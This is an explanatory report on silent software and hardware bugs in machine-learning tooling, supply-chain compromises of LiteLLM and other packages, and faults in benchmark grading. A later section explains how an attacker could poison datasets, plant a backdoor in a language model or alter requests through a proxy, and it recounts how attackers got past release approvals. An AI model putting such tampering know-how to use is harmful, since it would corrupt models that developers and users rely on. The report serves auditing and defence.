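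Wen and colleagues checked the arithmetic against the model's own code from Hugging Face, and they acknowledge that if a framework runs that same code, the check can't detect a bug in it. This is a realistic worry because Gwardys found three Hugging Face models that ignore their "attention mask", the input that tells a model which parts of a text are only padding, so padding changes their predictions. An image classifier in another popular library gave answers that depended on which other pictures were in the batch.

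### What goes wrong inside a compiler

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs that made the compiler produce wrong results without a warning. Of 138 compiler reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority over one year, 57 were about wrong outputs, almost as many as were about crashes. One such bug kept the language model OLMo from training properly.

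About 38 percent of the 116 bugs involved single operations or groups of them. The compiler broke a complicated operation into simpler ones, or merged several into one, and handled an unusual case incorrectly, such as a negative setting or an extremely large number. Another 34 percent involved memory. PyTorch programs often have two names for the same stored numbers, and a change made through one name should be visible through the other. The compiler sometimes failed to carry the change over, so one name still gave the old numbers. This was the most common kind of bug in the study.

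A further 20 percent arose when the compiler worked out what calculation the programmer's code described. In one example, a model returned the next number from a stored list each time it ran. Six runs should have given 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled version gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. To save time, the compiler had reused an earlier translation of the model without checking whether the model's counter had advanced.

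Some of the remaining bugs came from tools the compiler relies on. PyTorch hands part of the work to GCC, a conventional compiler, and had been using a setting that lets GCC rearrange arithmetic in ways that are not always safe. Two other bugs were in Triton, the compiler for GPU programs. Reading the source code of PyTorch's compiler would not have been enough to find the mistake in either case.

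### Searching for bugs automatically

Programmers often look for compiler bugs by fuzzing, which means using a program to generate large numbers of test cases, including strange ones that no person would think to write. Fuzzing for crashes is simple because a crash is obvious. Fuzzing for silent bugs also requires the correct output for comparison, and usually nobody has worked that out.

The most common solution is differential testing, in which the fuzzer runs the same case in two ways and checks whether the results differ. To test a compiler, it can run each generated model before and after compilation, and to test a mathematical library, it can run each function on a CPU and a GPU.

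Li and colleagues tested five fuzzers on old versions of PyTorch that contained 77 of the known bugs. They counted a bug as found if a fuzzer's test case failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Together the fuzzers found 26 of the 77, and none found more than 12 on its own. The fuzzers did best on single operations.

The fuzzers missed all 15 of the bugs that arose when the compiler was interpreting the programmer's code. Some of these, like the counter bug, appear only after repeated runs. A fuzzer that compiled that model, ran it once and got a 2 would report no bug. More often, the fuzzers missed bugs because they generated models full of mathematical operations but with little of the ordinary Python code that real models have around them. Li and colleagues therefore built a tool that uses a language model to rewrite existing tests in the style of past bugs. It found 23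 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed them all and marked 14 as high priority.

Differential testing also has problems that better test cases can't solve. A disagreement may be harmless if it comes from rounding or intended randomness, and agreement can hide a common-mode fault. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, divide silent bugs into nine types and conclude that eight of them have no fully general test of correctness. The exception is a wrong gradient. Because a gradient has a mathematical definition, a tester can change an input slightly, measure how much the output changes, and compare the result with the gradient the library computed. No such method exists for a misleading message, a model that changes when the user saves and reloads it, or a function that doesn't work as documented.

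Old bug reports can help find silent bugs. If one function had a certain bug, others that do a similar job may have it too. One old report, for example, described functions that changed a program-wide setting as a side effect. A language model can find functions with a similar purpose, write a test for each, and predict the correct result. In PyTorch, this approach found 31 previously unreported silent bugs. Comparing results from a CPU and a GPU would have missed 96 percent of them, often because a mistake in a function's logic is the same on every chip. Because a language model both writes the test and helps judge the result, a person still has to confirm each finding.

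### Serving software and the use of a reference

Programs that serve language models have an advantage here, because there is often a slower, simpler implementation of the same model to compare them with. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two of the most popular serving programs. The most common symptom, at 43.8 percent, was text that looked fine but scored worse on tests. The causes were spread quite evenly:

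| Cause | Share | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The serving program's own logic | 30.6% | Mistakes in handling simultaneous requests or in replaying recorded GPU operations |
| The description of the model | 25.5% | A wrong architecture, setting or chat template |
| Kernels | 24.5% | Mistakes in the small, specialised programs that run on the GPU |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | No mistake in the logic, but rounding errors build up |

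These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of bugs out of 70, so some bugs probably count under more than one cause. Either way, no single part of the software causes most of the bugs, so an auditor can't save much time by checking only one.

When vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3, it restricted every layer to recent text, although only some layers should have had that restriction. Accuracy on one standard test fell by nearly 30 percent, with no warning. In one arithmetic problem, the model correctly worked out that the sandwiches cost $15, the crisps $3 and the biscuits $2, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100 instead of $29. Someone reading that answer would naturally blame the model, and the developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

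In about half of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied, the developers had compared their program with another one. The researchers' tool, Ekka, automates this. A language model works out which parts of the serving program correspond to which parts of the reference, usually Hugging Face's version, and writes code to line up their intermediate results. Ekka then calculates an error ratio for each part:

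R = ‖target − precise reference‖ / ‖reference − precise reference‖.

The "precise reference" is the reference program run in 32-bit arithmetic. The bottom of the fraction therefore measures ordinary rounding error, and the top measures rounding error plus any mistake in the serving program. A ratio near 1 means the serving program is about as accurate as the reference. Ekka treats any ratio above 1.5 as suspicious and looks for the first part after which the ratio stays high.

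In the researchers' tests, 99 percent of correct parts stayed below about 1.4, while the faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to more than 1,000. On 17 real bugs, Ekka's top three guesses included the faulty part 80 percent of the time on the first attempt, at about $30 per diagnosis. It also diagnosed four open cases, and the developers agreed with all four. But it works only if the bug behaves the same way each time and the reference is correct. It would not suit an error that depends on the timing of requests, and it might not have worked well on the TPU bug, which changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

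### Faulty chips

All of these methods assume that the chip does the arithmetic correctly, but a chip that has a slight manufacturing defect or has begun to wear out can occasionally give a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Large training runs are likely to encounter it because they use thousands of chips for months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service, and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy one. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines gave identical results and any difference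 had to come from the hardware. In pretraining, the loss on the faulty machines looked much the same as on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones. Fine-tuning usually worked about as well as on a healthy machine, though on some machines the loss suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this ruined the model.

The loss is a particularly poor guide to some of these errors. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted different parts of the calculation in small language models. Errors in the part that decides which earlier words the model attends to barely moved the loss at first, yet caused the largest lasting change of any errors in the forward calculation. Errors elsewhere often caused a visible jump in the loss that later faded. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent GPU defects in 7,664 training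 runs and found that models tolerated most rare errors, but that defects in certain circuits or number formats could ruin a run. The usual remedy is to repeat calculations. Xia and colleagues' system does the most sensitive ones twice and uses checks that need less computation for the rest, which slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) instead watch for suspicious updates and recompute only the latest step when one appears.

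### The bugs that nobody has found

These studies can't be used to estimate how common silent bugs are, because they count only bugs that somebody noticed and, usually, also explained and fixed. Li and colleagues started with 253 reports of wrong output from the PyTorch compiler. They dropped 93 that the developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 whose cause was unclear. Gu and colleagues found 90 silent errors but left the 20 unresolved ones out of their breakdown of causes. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of causes, but they remove some of the most difficult cases.

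How developers keep records also affects bug counts. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) analysed 308 bugs in three training libraries: 168 from DeepSpeed, 131 from Colossal-AI and 9 from Megatron-LM. They included a bug only if its report was closed, labelled "bug" and linked to a fix. But Jiang and colleagues found more than 9 silent bugs in Megatron-LM and its companion library. The low count for Megatron-LM probably reflects how NVIDIA's developers label their reports, and is no reason to think the library is safer than the other two.

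Silent bugs are probably under-represented in these collections, since people report crashes much more readily. In an earlier study of 1,000 fixed bugs in deep learning frameworks, which Wen and colleagues cite, 24.3 percent gave wrong results without a crash. When Wen and colleagues searched for problems systematically, 52 percent of those they found were silent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wen and colleagues were testing brand-new models on different software. The age of the bugs is stronger evidence. Of the 31 silent bugs that Zhang and colleagues found in PyTorch, one of the most heavily used machine learning libraries, 74 percent had been there for more than three years.

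Anthropic's bugs were discovered because users noticed that Claude had been better the month before. If a bug were present throughout a model's training, users would have no earlier, better version to compare the model with, and would think it was just not very good at certain things.

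## What have attackers done with machine learning packages so far?

Attackers have mostly stolen passwords and access keys. Since 2022, they have repeatedly put malicious code into packages that machine learning developers install. This kind of attack is called a supply-chain compromise because it reaches victims through software they trust. The reports on the two attacks on LiteLLM, a popular AI tool, describe no altered model, dataset or test score, but the same access would often have been enough to alter one.

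### Two early cases

In December 2022 an attacker targeted PyTorch's "nightly" builds, experimental versions released every day. These builds needed torchtriton, PyTorch's copy of the Triton compiler, which the developers kept in their own repository. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and Python's installer installed it instead of PyTorch's version. The malicious package was available from 25 to 30 December and collected files from users' machines, including access keys. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

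Two years later, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, and PyPI published an analysis of the attack. The payload mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines instead of stealing keys.

### A security scanner as the way in

The first LiteLLM compromise, in March 2026, began with an attack on Trivy, an open-source scanner that searches software for known security holes. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP took over an account that Trivy's project used for automated jobs and published a malicious version of the scanner. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep and build their code.

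Projects usually ask for a tool by label, and GitHub fetches whatever the label points to at that moment, so even a project that had deliberately stayed with an old version could receive the malicious code. Asking for a version by its hash, a code calculated from the contents, avoids this problem because altered contents have a different hash.

LiteLLM lets a program call more than a hundred language models from different companies through a single interface. Its build process ran the security scanner Trivy with access to LiteLLM's secrets, including a token (a long password for programs) that let its holder publish new versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack on LiteLLM to a token exposed through Trivy, as it does a similar attack on a package from the communications company Telnyx. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written while the investigation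 was still under way, the maintainers said only that they believed the attackers got in through the scanner.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so developers who installed from it were safe, but an audit of it would not have found the malicious code.

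The malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI blocked them. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports a count by Daniel Hnyk, who put the period at 46 minutes and found 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public records. The number of victims could be higher or lower, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day and a single download can end up on many machines.

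Hnyk also reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM, and that 88 percent of them allowed the malicious versions. People who had never chosen to install LiteLLM could therefore have received the malware by installing one of those packages while the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it specified an exact version of every dependency.

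The discovery was partly luck. Callum McMahon, a developer, noticed that his computer had run out of memory and stopped responding soon after Python started, and he traced the problem to LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* attributes this to a mistake in the malware, which kept starting new copies of itself. McMahon confirmed the problem with Claude's help and reported it to PyPI, as Willison notes in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026). Thompson's backdoored compiler was also discovered, to the extent that it was, through a bug in the backdoor. If the LiteLLM malware had been better written, it might have stayed on PyPI for much longer.

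The payload collected passwords and keys for cloud services, databases and remote logins. The attackers went from a scanner to a tool that used the scanner, and then to the users of that tool. One of those users, Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI laboratories, suffered a breach linked to the March attack.

LiteLLM would have been safer from this attack without Trivy, its security scanner, so adding checks to a toolchain can also add risk. A scanner runs automatically and often, it needs to read a great deal, and developers tend to trust it because its purpose is security. Developers should still scan software, but a scanner doesn't need a publishing token, and a build can run it on a separate machine that holds no secrets. An auditor who lists the tools that could have affected a model should include the auditing tools.

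After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers changed their credentials and hired Google's Mandiant security team to help investigate. They also compared earlier releases with the matching versions of the source code, and listed 20 PyPI packages and 20 container images as clean. This check makes sense for an attack that leaves the source untouched, because a malicious upload would contain something the source does not.

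### Attacks on a training library and a model developer's package

In April 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Many developers use this library to run the training loop and save the weights, so it has much more direct access to the model than LiteLLM does. The reported payload stole credentials. But code inside Lightning runs in the same program as the training and can reach the weights, the data and the loss function, so an attacker could also use it to tamper with training.

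The following month, attackers compromised version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the package for calling the French company Mistral's models. It was one of two PyPI packages in a campaign that also affected more than 170 JavaScript packages. The security company Aikido discovered the campaign on 11 May. LiteLLM announced that this attack had not affected it because it contacts Mistral's servers directly and never installs the package. Having fewer dependencies gives attackers fewer ways into a tool, but its developers have to write and maintain more code themselves.

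### LiteLLM's release system turns out malware

The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM was more serious than the one in March because the malicious version came from the project's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), an unusually frank account by two LiteLLM staff members, explains how this happened. The last entry in this timeline comes from a news report.

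| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A LiteLLM developer puts a configuration file in a public repository. It contains the master key to an internal tool. Staff soon remove the file, but nobody revokes the key. |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the tool, and finds a GitHub token there that belongs to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. |
| 21 October, about 11:40 | LiteLLM's release system publishes the malicious version, 1.107.0. |
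| Shortly before 13:00 | The maintainers find out. |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops distributing the package. |
| 14:20 | The maintainers finish removing the container images, after waking the people who have access to them. |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying out stolen logins. |

The internal tool was an experimental system in which AI agents wrote changes to LiteLLM's code and submitted them for review. The agents needed little more than permission to propose changes, but someone had given the system the owner's personal token, which allowed full control over every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before a sensitive action, but it doesn't do this for tokens of that type.

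The attacker then wrote automated jobs that ran inside LiteLLM's repositories and copied out their secrets. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports that these jobs ran 11 days before the malicious release. The secrets included the tokens of two engineers with permission to manage the project. The attacker also got into several other internal systems, where they mainly looked for keys to AI companies' models.

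The attacker had three people's tokens, so they could make changes in one person's name and approve them in another's. They first tried to alter the release system so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. They could not get this change approved because few accounts could approve changes to that system. They then used the owner's token to turn off the restriction, which was more likely to attract attention.

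The attacker still needed approval to publish a release. Normally, an authorised engineer started a release and a special account approved it, and that account worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

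The harm known so far is again theft. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the cloud security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals do this to run models at the account holder's expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Martin also reports that Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. The October attacker is unidentified.

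### Why the changes made after March did not prevent October

After the first attack, LiteLLM built a new release system with isolated environments, stronger security checks and a clearer separation between building and publishing, which was in place by 30 March. It also started signing its container images, paid outside specialists to examine part of its code, and offered rewards for reports of security holes. In *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM accepts that this work did not prevent the second attack.

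The sequence of events suggests why. In March the attackers had a publishing token and bypassed the release system. A better release system with new credentials is a good defence against that. In October the attacker had the rights of the organisation's owner, who decides what the release system checks and who must approve its releases. A stricter system doesn't help much against someone who can change its rules. The malicious version even had a genuine signature, which shows where a file came from but not that it is safe.

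The relaxed approval rule probably made the attack easier, though Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the two engineers' tokens mainly to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

Requiring two approvals was also a weaker safeguard than it looked, because the same automated jobs had access to both engineers' tokens and one intrusion was enough to get both. The rule assumes that an attacker who deceives or impersonates one engineer still has to get past another. Like two compilers that share a component, the approvals looked independent but could fail together. Requiring somebody to touch a device in the office would have avoided this weakness, at least until someone with the owner's rights turned that requirement off.

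Most of the controls helped. Staff noticed the exposed file, and the restriction on the release system stopped the attacker's first attempt. The attack depended on two ordinary lapses: nobody revoked a key, and a token had far more permissions than it needed. Neither lapse was in the release system, so even a very careful audit of that system alone could have missed both.

LiteLLM's response went further this time. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not reached, and began to revoke every token for every internal system and supplier. It replaced its signing key on 23 October, and from 15 November it signed releases without a stored key. That leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not by itself stop an attacker who controls the release system. A comparison with the official source code, like the one LiteLLM made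 after March, should have exposed version 1.107.0, because the release system had built it from a different repository. For the comparison to protect users, somebody would have to make it outside the release system before they installed the package.

### From stolen keys to altered models

In November 2026, attackers compromised a package belonging to Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. The payload was again reportedly designed to steal credentials.

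An auditor needs to know whether any of these attackers also changed a model. The LiteLLM reports contain no evidence that they did, but in many cases the attackers would have had the opportunity.

The simplest opportunity to tamper with a model is on the infected machine. A malicious package runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so if that person can save a new version of a model, the package usually can too. Martin reports that, according to Microsoft, the October malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. On a machine used for training, it would have run alongside the training program and could have altered the data before training, the code during training or the weights afterwards.

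Stolen keys extend this to other machines, and the attacker can use them long after the malicious package is gone. The March payload looked for keys to cloud storage, where developers commonly keep their datasets and weights, and to Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run training and other jobs on large groups of machines. A thief can do only what each key permits. A read-only key, for example, lets a thief copy a dataset but not edit it. But developers often give keys more access than necessary, as with LiteLLM's owner token.

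An attacker with write access may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. The breach at Mercor therefore matters even if the thieves only wanted to copy files, because an attacker who could edit a supplier's datasets might reach several laboratories' models without breaking into any of the laboratories.

LiteLLM gives attackers another opportunity because it passes a program's requests to a model and returns the answers. Developers who use it to collect training examples from a model or to test one depend on it to deliver requests and answers unchanged. A malicious version could add a sentence to certain requests or alter certain answers, which would change the training data or the test score without modifying any model.

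An accident in July 2026 shows that such a change can be hard to see. For six days, two versions of LiteLLM moved developers' standing instructions to a different place in some requests that the coding tool Claude Code sent to Claude through Amazon's cloud. The answers were still correct and no error messages appeared, but the change stopped Claude from reusing work it had already done on earlier parts of a conversation. The customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much per day as before. LiteLLM says that the bill and the rate of reuse were the only symptoms, and a deliberate change that didn't affect the bill would not have produced even those.

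### How much the lack of reports is worth

If nobody has reported an altered model, that is some evidence that it hasn't happened. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely people would have been to notice. Let p be the probability, before any investigation, that a certain compromise led to an altered model, and let r be the chance that somebody would have discovered and reported the alteration if there was one. Assuming that nobody reports an alteration that didn't happen, the probability after hearing no report is

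p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If p is 10 percent and investigators would catch nine alterations in ten, hearing of none reduces the probability to about 1.1 percent. If they would catch only one in twenty, it falls to about 9.5 percent, so the auditor learns almost nothing from the lack of reports. These numbers are illustrative, but there are good reasons to think that r, the share of alterations investigators would catch, is low.

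Investigators of these attacks have mostly looked for things other than changes to models or datasets. After the March attack, LiteLLM told affected users to replace their passwords and keys, search their machines for a particular file, and check where they had installed the malicious versions. This was good advice against theft, but it did not include checking whether any model or dataset had changed.

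Theft also leaves more traces than tampering does. Malware that steals keys has to send them somewhere, and the thief then has to use them, which is how Wiz could see the stolen logins being used within hours. An attacker who has altered a file of weights doesn't need to do anything more, and a backdoor with a rare trigger may never be discovered.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because in all of them the attacker released malicious code publicly. Tens of thousands of downloads give many people a chance to notice a problem, yet the March release was exposed so quickly only because the malware had a bug. An attacker who wanted to change one laboratory's model would have good reason not to publish anything. The October attacker had an owner's access to LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days before the malicious release, and the intrusion was discovered because of that release. Companies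 that discover tampering with a private model may not announce it.

Attackers' motives are a better reason to think alterations have been rare. Stolen keys are worth money straight away, while planting a backdoor takes time and some knowledge of the victim's training, and has no obvious buyer. The October attacker almost immediately began testing which AI models the stolen accounts could use, which suggests they wanted to run models cheaply. On this evidence, most of the known attackers probably never tried to alter a model. But this argument applies to ordinary criminals and is much weaker for a government or a competitor, which might value a hidden backdoor more than a few thousand logins.

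A developer who ran one of the malicious versions can check for tampering by hashing each dataset and weights file again and comparing the results with hashes calculated before the attack. This will reveal any later change to those files, provided the earlier hashes were kept somewhere the stolen keys could not reach. Rounding differences don't affect the check, because it compares stored files and doesn't repeat the model's arithmetic. The check can't show that a model is untampered if it was being trained while the malware was on the machine, because there is no earlier copy of the finished weights to compare. Replacing the passwords doesn't help with such a model either, because it only keeps the attacker from making further changes.

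## Can the tools that score models be trusted?

The tools that score models can't be trusted until somebody has checked them. A malicious package can alter a test score without touching the model, but so can ordinary mistakes in the test, which are common. Researchers have recently audited many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models, and found wrong answer keys and graders that reject correct answers. A single fault can move a score by more than 80 percentage points. Faulty graders can also damage the model itself, because developers use graders to train models as well as to test them.

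### The stages of a score

A score is the output of a chain of programs:

score = average(grade(read(run(model, prompt(items))))).

In the formula, read from the inside out, the evaluation harness takes the test items, puts each one into a prompt, runs the model, picks the answer out of the model's reply, grades it, and averages the grades. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, use almost the same formula, but treat picking out the answer and grading it as one stage. They ran ten language models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks totaling 48,662 questions and found faults at every stage.

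| Stage | Example of a fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The answer key is wrong | An automated checker confirmed 238 errors among 998 suspect answers |
| Prompt | The template contains a placeholder where the answer should go | Four of the ten models copied it, continued the instructions or wrote almost nothing |
| Running the model | The harness stops the model at the first line break | Qwen3.6 never got as far as an answer and lost 85.9 points |
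| Reading the answer | One rule wants only the answer; another accepts any reply that starts with it | The same replies from one model score 0.3% or 80.0% |
| Grading | Graders differ on whether a related name for a hacking group counts | Scores differ by up to 70 points |
| Averaging | The harness leaves out answers it can't read | Gemma-4 scores 100% or 0.2% |

Google's Gemma-4 got a perfect score on a 1,000-question test because the harness could read only two of its answers, both correct, and left the other 998 out of the score. With a standardised harness, it scored 70.9 percent. Another benchmark limited replies to five tokens, but the cloud service running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The harness treated the error messages as answers and gave the model 0.3 percent because a few happened to contain the correct letter. When Berriche and colleagues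 raised the limit to 16, the model scored 81.4 percent.

Much smaller errors can change a ranking. Suppose two models take a test of 100 arithmetic problems. Model A solves 80 and model B solves 70. Model A writes a quarter of its answers like "7.00", whether they are right or wrong, while model B always writes "7", as the answer key does.

| How the harness treats "7.00" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
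| Compares the values | 80/100 = 80% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Marks it wrong | 60/100 = 60% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Leaves it out of the average | 60/75 = 80% | 70/100 = 70% |

If the harness marks "7.00" wrong, the weaker model ranks first. When a model solves a share s of the problems and the harness rejects a share u of its correct answers, the reported score is s(1 − u). Model A's score is therefore 0.8(1 − u), which falls below the weaker model's 0.7 once the harness rejects more than one in eight of A's correct answers. Leaving out the unreadable answers gives the right result here only because A's style is unrelated to whether its answer is correct.

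### How much rankings depend on the harness

To see how much these choices affect comparisons, Berriche and colleagues reran all ten models with a harness that standardised nine settings, such as the prompt's format and the rule for reading answers, but kept the questions and answer keys the same. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the smallest benchmark, with 100 questions, all four models that specialise in cybersecurity fell three to seven places, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47. This is a practical problem because people often choose specialised models by their rank on such tests.

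The evidence for these faults varies in strength. To study reading, grading and averaging, the researchers mostly kept the models' original replies and changed only the rule, so nothing else could have caused the difference. Changes to the prompt or how the model runs require new replies, which may also differ for other reasons. For the rankings, the researchers also redrew the questions at random 5,000 times. Every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7 percent of the draws, so chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain these shifts.

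The new rankings may still be wrong. The standardised harness uses a language model to read and grade answers, and Berriche and colleagues offer it as a diagnostic tool, not a universal standard. Some scoring choices have no right answer. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 percent when the harness read its written answers and 86.6 percent when the harness compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. For Qwen3.6, the same two methods gave 85.9 and 59.2 percent. A developer who can choose the method after seeing both results can make either model look much better.

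Outsiders often can't tell which choices a developer made. Berriche and colleagues needed 72 settings for the eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. They recommend publishing the harness as working code and keeping every raw reply. An outsider with both could grade the replies again with independent software, without running the model. This would not reveal a fault in the prompt or in how the model ran.

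### Broken questions leave a pattern

Even a perfect harness gives a misleading score if the questions are bad. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found a way to pick out suspicious questions without reading them, using records of which models answered each question correctly. The records covered between 40 and 91 models per benchmark.

A benchmark that reports one average score assumes that all its questions measure roughly the same ability. If so, a model that answers one question correctly should be more likely to answer another correctly. For any two questions, let a be the share of models that get both right, d the share that get both wrong, and b and c the shares that get only the first or only the second right. Then

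ad − bc ≥ 0.

In a made-up example, 80 models answer two sound questions. 30 models get both right, 30 get both wrong, 10 get only the first right, and 10 get only the second right, so ad − bc is (30 × 30 − 10 × 10)/80² = 0.125. If the answer key for the second question is wrong, the harness tends to mark strong models down on it, and the 30s and 10s might swap, giving −0.125. Truong and colleagues calculated a related correlation, which has the same sign as ad − bc, for every pair of questions and flagged the questions that fitted worst with the rest.

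Human experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. Two medical professionals reviewed the medical ones and a native speaker reviewed the Thai one. On the benchmark where the flags were most accurate, 84 percent of the flagged questions were faulty. On GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier systematic review had missed. In one, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the question gave its prices to the cent. Faults in this benchmark have affected how models compare, with DeepSeek-R1 ranking third from the bottom before the earlier review and second from the top after it.

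The method needs many different models, preferably 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It also misses some faults because it only compares questions with one another. If the harness can't read any of one model's answers, that model appears to fail every question, as a very weak model would. A wrong answer key can also go undetected if every model gives the correct answer and the harness marks them all wrong, because identical scores on a question can't correlate with scores on other questions.

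### Language models as auditors

Many newer benchmarks give a model tasks to do on a computer, such as analysing a dataset. Each task has instructions, a reference solution, a script that evaluates the result, and an environment to work in. Each part can look reasonable by itself and still contradict another. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives all four parts to a language model and has it look for contradictions.

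Tu and colleagues tried it on the 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench, which the benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. The audit found 12 defects, and the creators confirmed them all. One task told the model to analyse a file of heart recordings taken at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution used a file recorded at 100 hertz. Another required a list of drugs written as chemical formulas in a standard text notation, but the evaluation script searched the list for the drugs' ordinary names, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

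The confirmations show that the 12 defects are real, but not how many others BenchGuard missed. To measure that, Tu and colleagues tested it on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark. Experts had independently corrected 24 problems in 17 of these tasks. The best single language model found 13 of the problems (54.2 percent), and five models together found 20 (83.3 percent). The researchers used another language model to match the findings to the experts' corrections, but they checked every exact match by hand and found no mistakes. The audit with all five models cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

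Using several models clearly helps, though less than it would if their mistakes were independent. The five models found 11, 9, 12, 13 and 8 of the 24 problems. If each had missed problems independently, the chance that all five would miss a given one would be

13/24 × 15/24 × 12/24 × 11/24 × 16/24 ≈ 5 percent,

and together they should have found about 23. They found 20, probably because some problems are hard for every model. John Knight and Nancy Leveson saw the same thing in programs by different human authors.

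The models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including many that matched no correction. Sorting through these took just under an hour. Most were minor or debatable, but five groups pointed to likely faults that the experts had not recorded. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, and all five models flagged this. Tu and colleagues suggest that experts overlook such things because the reasons are obvious to them. Human and machine reviewers therefore work well together, provided that a person makes the final decision. BenchGuard attaches a confidence level to each finding, but these levels are not calibrated, so a finding marked 90 percent certain isn't necessarily right nine times in ten.

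*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit. The team's tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault, serious enough to make the task unsolvable, in 25.7 percent of them. The rate was 13.2 percent for mathematics and 14.1 percent for coding, but 41.5 percent for medicine and 42.2 percent for safety and alignment. The researchers attributed these differences to complicated environments and grading. Safety tests, for example, often rely on detailed marking schemes or on another language model as the judge.

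The figure of 25.7 percent counts the auditor's reports, not confirmed faults. Wang and colleagues reviewed a sample of 56 major findings by hand and fully agreed with 73 percent. If that rate held throughout, nearer a fifth of tasks would have a real major fault. But the sample came from only 12 benchmarks, and the auditor also misses faults. The survey covered only the files that define each task. On eight benchmarks, the researchers also ran a fuller audit that included records of models attempting the tasks. The file-only audit caught, on average, about half of the major faults found by the fuller one. Even the fuller audit found only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had separately set out to fix. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

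An auditor that is itself a language model may also share the weaknesses of the models it tests. Agreement among models is poor evidence of a fault in a benchmark. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions where most of their models disagreed with the answer key, then had an automated checker look up the answers. The checker rejected 65.4 percent of the flags and confirmed 23.8 percent. A benchmark editor who trusted the majority would have replaced far more correct answers than wrong ones.

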